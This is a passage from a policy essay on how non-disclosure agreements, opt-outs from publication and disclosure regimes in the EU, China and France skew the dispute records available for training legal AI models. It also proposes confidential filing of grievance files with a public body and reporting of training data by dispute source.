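Even for the people it covers, a right to speak produces testimony rather than a dataset. The warehouse worker might talk to a journalist, post on a forum or tell only her sister. Her employer would still have no duty to release the rota, the interview notes or the outcome letter. Any account that reached the training data would give only her side, the same weakness forum posts have. It might also omit the remedy, since a clause that keeps only the settlement sum secret could well remain valid.

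People may stay silent even when the law lets them speak. In *NDAs must never be used to silence victims* (Moran, 2026), the MP Layla Moran describes a group of women who reported sexual assaults at an Oxford college. The college asked each of them to sign a gagging order. Moran writes that the orders weren't legally binding, but the women believed they couldn't talk even to their families or doctors.

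Employers also keep using clauses that go too far. The barrister Georgina Calvert-Lee still sees "over-reaching NDAs" in settlement agreements (So, 2026, *UK government seeks to stem the use of NDAs to silence individuals*). The solicitors' regulator for England and Wales has warned that it will act against lawyers who misuse NDAs. Moran wants to ban lawyers from drafting such clauses, which would help people who don't know that a clause is void.

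### Who would still choose silence?

Some workers want confidentiality, and section 202A lets the government define "excepted agreements" that allow it. Legal Futures' *Government sets out conditions for ‘excepted’ NDAs* describes proposals under which the worker would have to ask for secrecy in writing after receiving independent advice. The worker could still talk to lawyers and close family, but not to friends. BCLP's *Employment Rights Act 2025 consultations NDAs and TUPE in focus* adds that the worker would have 14 days to withdraw.

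These conditions should protect workers from pressure, but the exception could distort the public evidence. Suppose 100 workers settle harassment claims. Sixty receive £5,000 and remain free to talk, while forty receive £15,000 and ask for secrecy, perhaps because the employer has made clear that it would pay more for it. If everyone who was free to talk revealed their sum, the average of the public settlements would be £5,000, although the average of all 100 would be £9,000. A model trained on the public figures could then learn to recommend settlements that are too small.

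Opt-outs create the same problem for awards. ICSID treats a party's silence as consent to publish an award, but if either party objects within 60 days, it publishes only excerpts. A party that expects more similar cases has more reason to object to an embarrassing award. A rule could require the institution to list every objection, with the type of dispute and who won, so that researchers could measure the damage.

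Employers warn that they will settle less often if they can't buy silence, which is plausible for some cases. Suppose an employer would pay £9,000 to end the warehouse worker's claim and another £4,000 for her silence, and she won't accept less than £11,500. With an NDA, they can settle for anything between £11,500 and £13,000. Without one, the employer will pay only £9,000, so the case continues. If she would accept £8,000, they would still settle without an NDA, but she might lose the extra money for her silence.

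Existing evidence suggests that parties still settle under disclosure rules that don't make the terms public. Most of the New York injury cases settled even though lawyers had to file the amounts in confidence. Most of the American Arbitration Association's employment cases in 2025 also settled, although California requires the association to report on many of its cases. But neither example shows how many cases would have settled without the rule, so they offer little reassurance about a rule that made the terms public.

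Privacy is a stronger objection to publishing whole files. A grievance may name witnesses who never agreed to take part, and removing their names may not conceal who they are if the warehouse has only twelve employees. An editor might also have to remove the shift pattern, the supervisor's role and the exact words of the remarks at issue, which a model would need to understand the decision.

### Reasons written for a database

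The EU has tried something close to a public register of private rulings. Under its Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post, limits its reach or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons. As *Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU* (2023) explains, the statement must describe the content and the restriction, disclose any use of automated systems, and identify whether the content broke the law or the platform's terms. Platforms also send these statements to a public database that the European Commission manages.

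*Automated Transparency* (2024) points out that the database contains individual decisions, whereas earlier transparency efforts mostly offered totals for six months or more. Moderation also resembles an internal HR process in that a company applies its own rules to someone who depends on it. If the database worked well, it would be a good model for grievance decisions.

Disclosure under the DSA has worked badly so far. *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an early audit, found that only 3 of 16 very large platforms filled in the optional field for the content's language. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) describes a more serious problem. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports but recorded none in the database. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) found that many of the earlier problems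 remained, including vague classifications and inconsistent data.

A model trained on these entries could learn to attribute software's decisions to humans. The entries also give no way to check whether a decision was right, because the database describes the removed post without reproducing it. Platforms have to submit each statement promptly, so an entry can't show whether the user later won an appeal.

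The audits give some support to the fear that people write blander reasons when they know outsiders will read them. A platform can satisfy the rule with a stock phrase, and a model learns no more from a million copies of that phrase than from one. But the audits don't compare the public reasons with what moderators wrote internally, so the platforms' reasons may have been just as bland before the rule. Researchers could test this directly for grievances by comparing an employer's outcome letters from the year before a publication rule took effect with those from the year after.

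### Limits in China and France

China's Supreme People's Court opened a national website for judgments in 2013. It grew to more than 100 million documents, making it the largest public archive of judgments in the world, and much of the Chinese research on legal AI depends on such judgments. The site later became less open, which shows how easily a government can reverse a disclosure policy. Even at its most open, it generally excluded divorces and cases that ended in mediation, so it left out most agreed outcomes by design.

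Courts then cut back, and between 2020 and 2023 the number of documents they added each year fell by more than half. The Supreme People's Court set up a separate database that only court staff could use, and it had also removed older cases. In *Rolling Back Transparency in China's Courts* (2023), Liebman, Stern and colleagues used their own copy of 42 million cases to study which criminal cases had disappeared. They attribute the deletions to several overlapping concerns, including the courts' image, unflattering social problems and copycat crimes.

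Deleting decisions after publication adds another selection effect. A developer who downloaded the site in 2018 and one who downloaded it in 2024 would have different pictures of Chinese crime before 2018, and the second could not tell what was missing without the first one's copy. China's politics make it a poor guide to how a British or American disclosure rule would work, but any public archive can shrink after complaints about privacy or embarrassment. The rule should therefore require the archive to keep a permanent count of the decisions it removes, with the reasons.

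France kept its judgments available but restricted one use of them. A 2019 law on the justice system made it a crime to reuse the names of judges or court clerks to evaluate, compare or predict how they decide. The maximum penalty is five years in prison. Supporters wanted to protect judges from pressure and to stop litigants from seeking out favourable judges.

Developers can still train a model on French judgments, but they can't lawfully compare named judges to check whether the model has absorbed the habits of a few unusually strict ones. If a similar ban had covered American arbitrators, Egan, Matvos and Seru couldn't have done their study. A disclosure rule can therefore release plenty of text and still block the research needed to find bias in that text. A better compromise would let approved researchers analyse named decision-makers and publish the results without the names.

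### Filing in confidence

That compromise suggests a middle course between secrecy and publication, in which the law requires people to file records with a public body that lets vetted researchers use them under strict conditions. New York's closing statements already work roughly this way, but they record only money. A version for grievances would have to include both sides' accounts, the evidence, the outcome letter and any remedy.

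A disclosure rule could require only a random sample of files, which the public body, not the employer, would draw from a complete list. Acas's lower estimate is about 375,000 formal grievances a year, so a 1% sample would provide about 3,700 files. If the files are independent, that is enough to estimate how often employers uphold complaints to within about two percentage points. The sample would be too small to train a model from scratch, but it could show where an existing model's advice differs from employers' decisions. Experts could then judge which was fairer.

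There is a precedent for starting with large employers. Lewis Silkin notes that those with at least 250 employees already have to publish gender pay gap figures every year. But a sample limited to them would leave out small firms, where a complaint is less likely to produce a file. The body could interview workers and managers at a few hundred small firms instead, though their accounts would be less complete.

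Confidential filing only partly answers the main objections. Employers would have less reason to write for the public, but their lawyers would still know that a researcher might read the letter. Managers might also handle more complaints informally to keep them off the list. A repeat of the Acas survey could detect this. If the share of workers in conflict who complained formally fell sharply after the rule began, while the amount of conflict stayed the same, the new archive would probably be missing cases that employers had handled informally.

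Researchers could also ask both people, six months later, whether the remedy had worked. Most private files don't record this, so no publication rule could release it. Their answers may be more useful than the original letter for teaching a model about repairing a working relationship.

The law would have to specify whether researchers may train models on the files or only test them. Testing exposes much less than training. Any training would need the same safeguards against leaks as training inside an employer's own systems. The law should also specify whether a company may sell the resulting model, because workers who accept research into fair treatment might object to helping an insurer predict the lowest offer they would accept.

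### Rules about models

All of these rules regulate the people who hold dispute records, whereas the EU's AI Act regulates those who build or use models. The act classes an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to help a court research facts and law and apply the law to a case, or to do similar work in arbitration, mediation or other alternative dispute resolution. The act's introduction limits the alternative dispute resolution category to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. Many systems that employers use to decide on promotion or dismissal are also high-risk.

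Article 10 of the act requires the data behind a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for its purpose. Developers must also identify any gaps in the data that would prevent compliance, and how to fill them. A company that sold a mediation system trained only on court judgments would have to explain why judgments represent the disputes the system was meant to mediate. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for such systems to as late as December 2027.

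Article 10 gives developers a reason to look for private records but doesn't give anyone a right to see them. A developer who can't get access to settlements might narrow the system's stated purpose, for instance to summarising documents. A general chatbot also doesn't become high-risk just because the warehouse worker asks it whether her employer treated her fairly.

A separate duty covers general-purpose models like the ones behind chatbots. Since August 2025, developers who release a new one in the EU must publish a summary of its training content, while developers of models already on the market have until August 2027. Under the Commission's template, they must list the main public datasets and the websites from which they took the most text, but need only describe privately obtained data in general terms. A reader might learn that a developer had collected text from Reddit or a court's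 website, but not how much of that text concerned disputes, or whether a licensed archive contained any grievances.

A more useful summary would break down the dispute records by source and type of outcome. If a developer reported 200,000 judgments, 600 awards and no grievance decisions or settlements, an employer could see that the data left out the ways its own disputes usually end. The employer would still have to test the model's advice, because later training might have made up for the gap.
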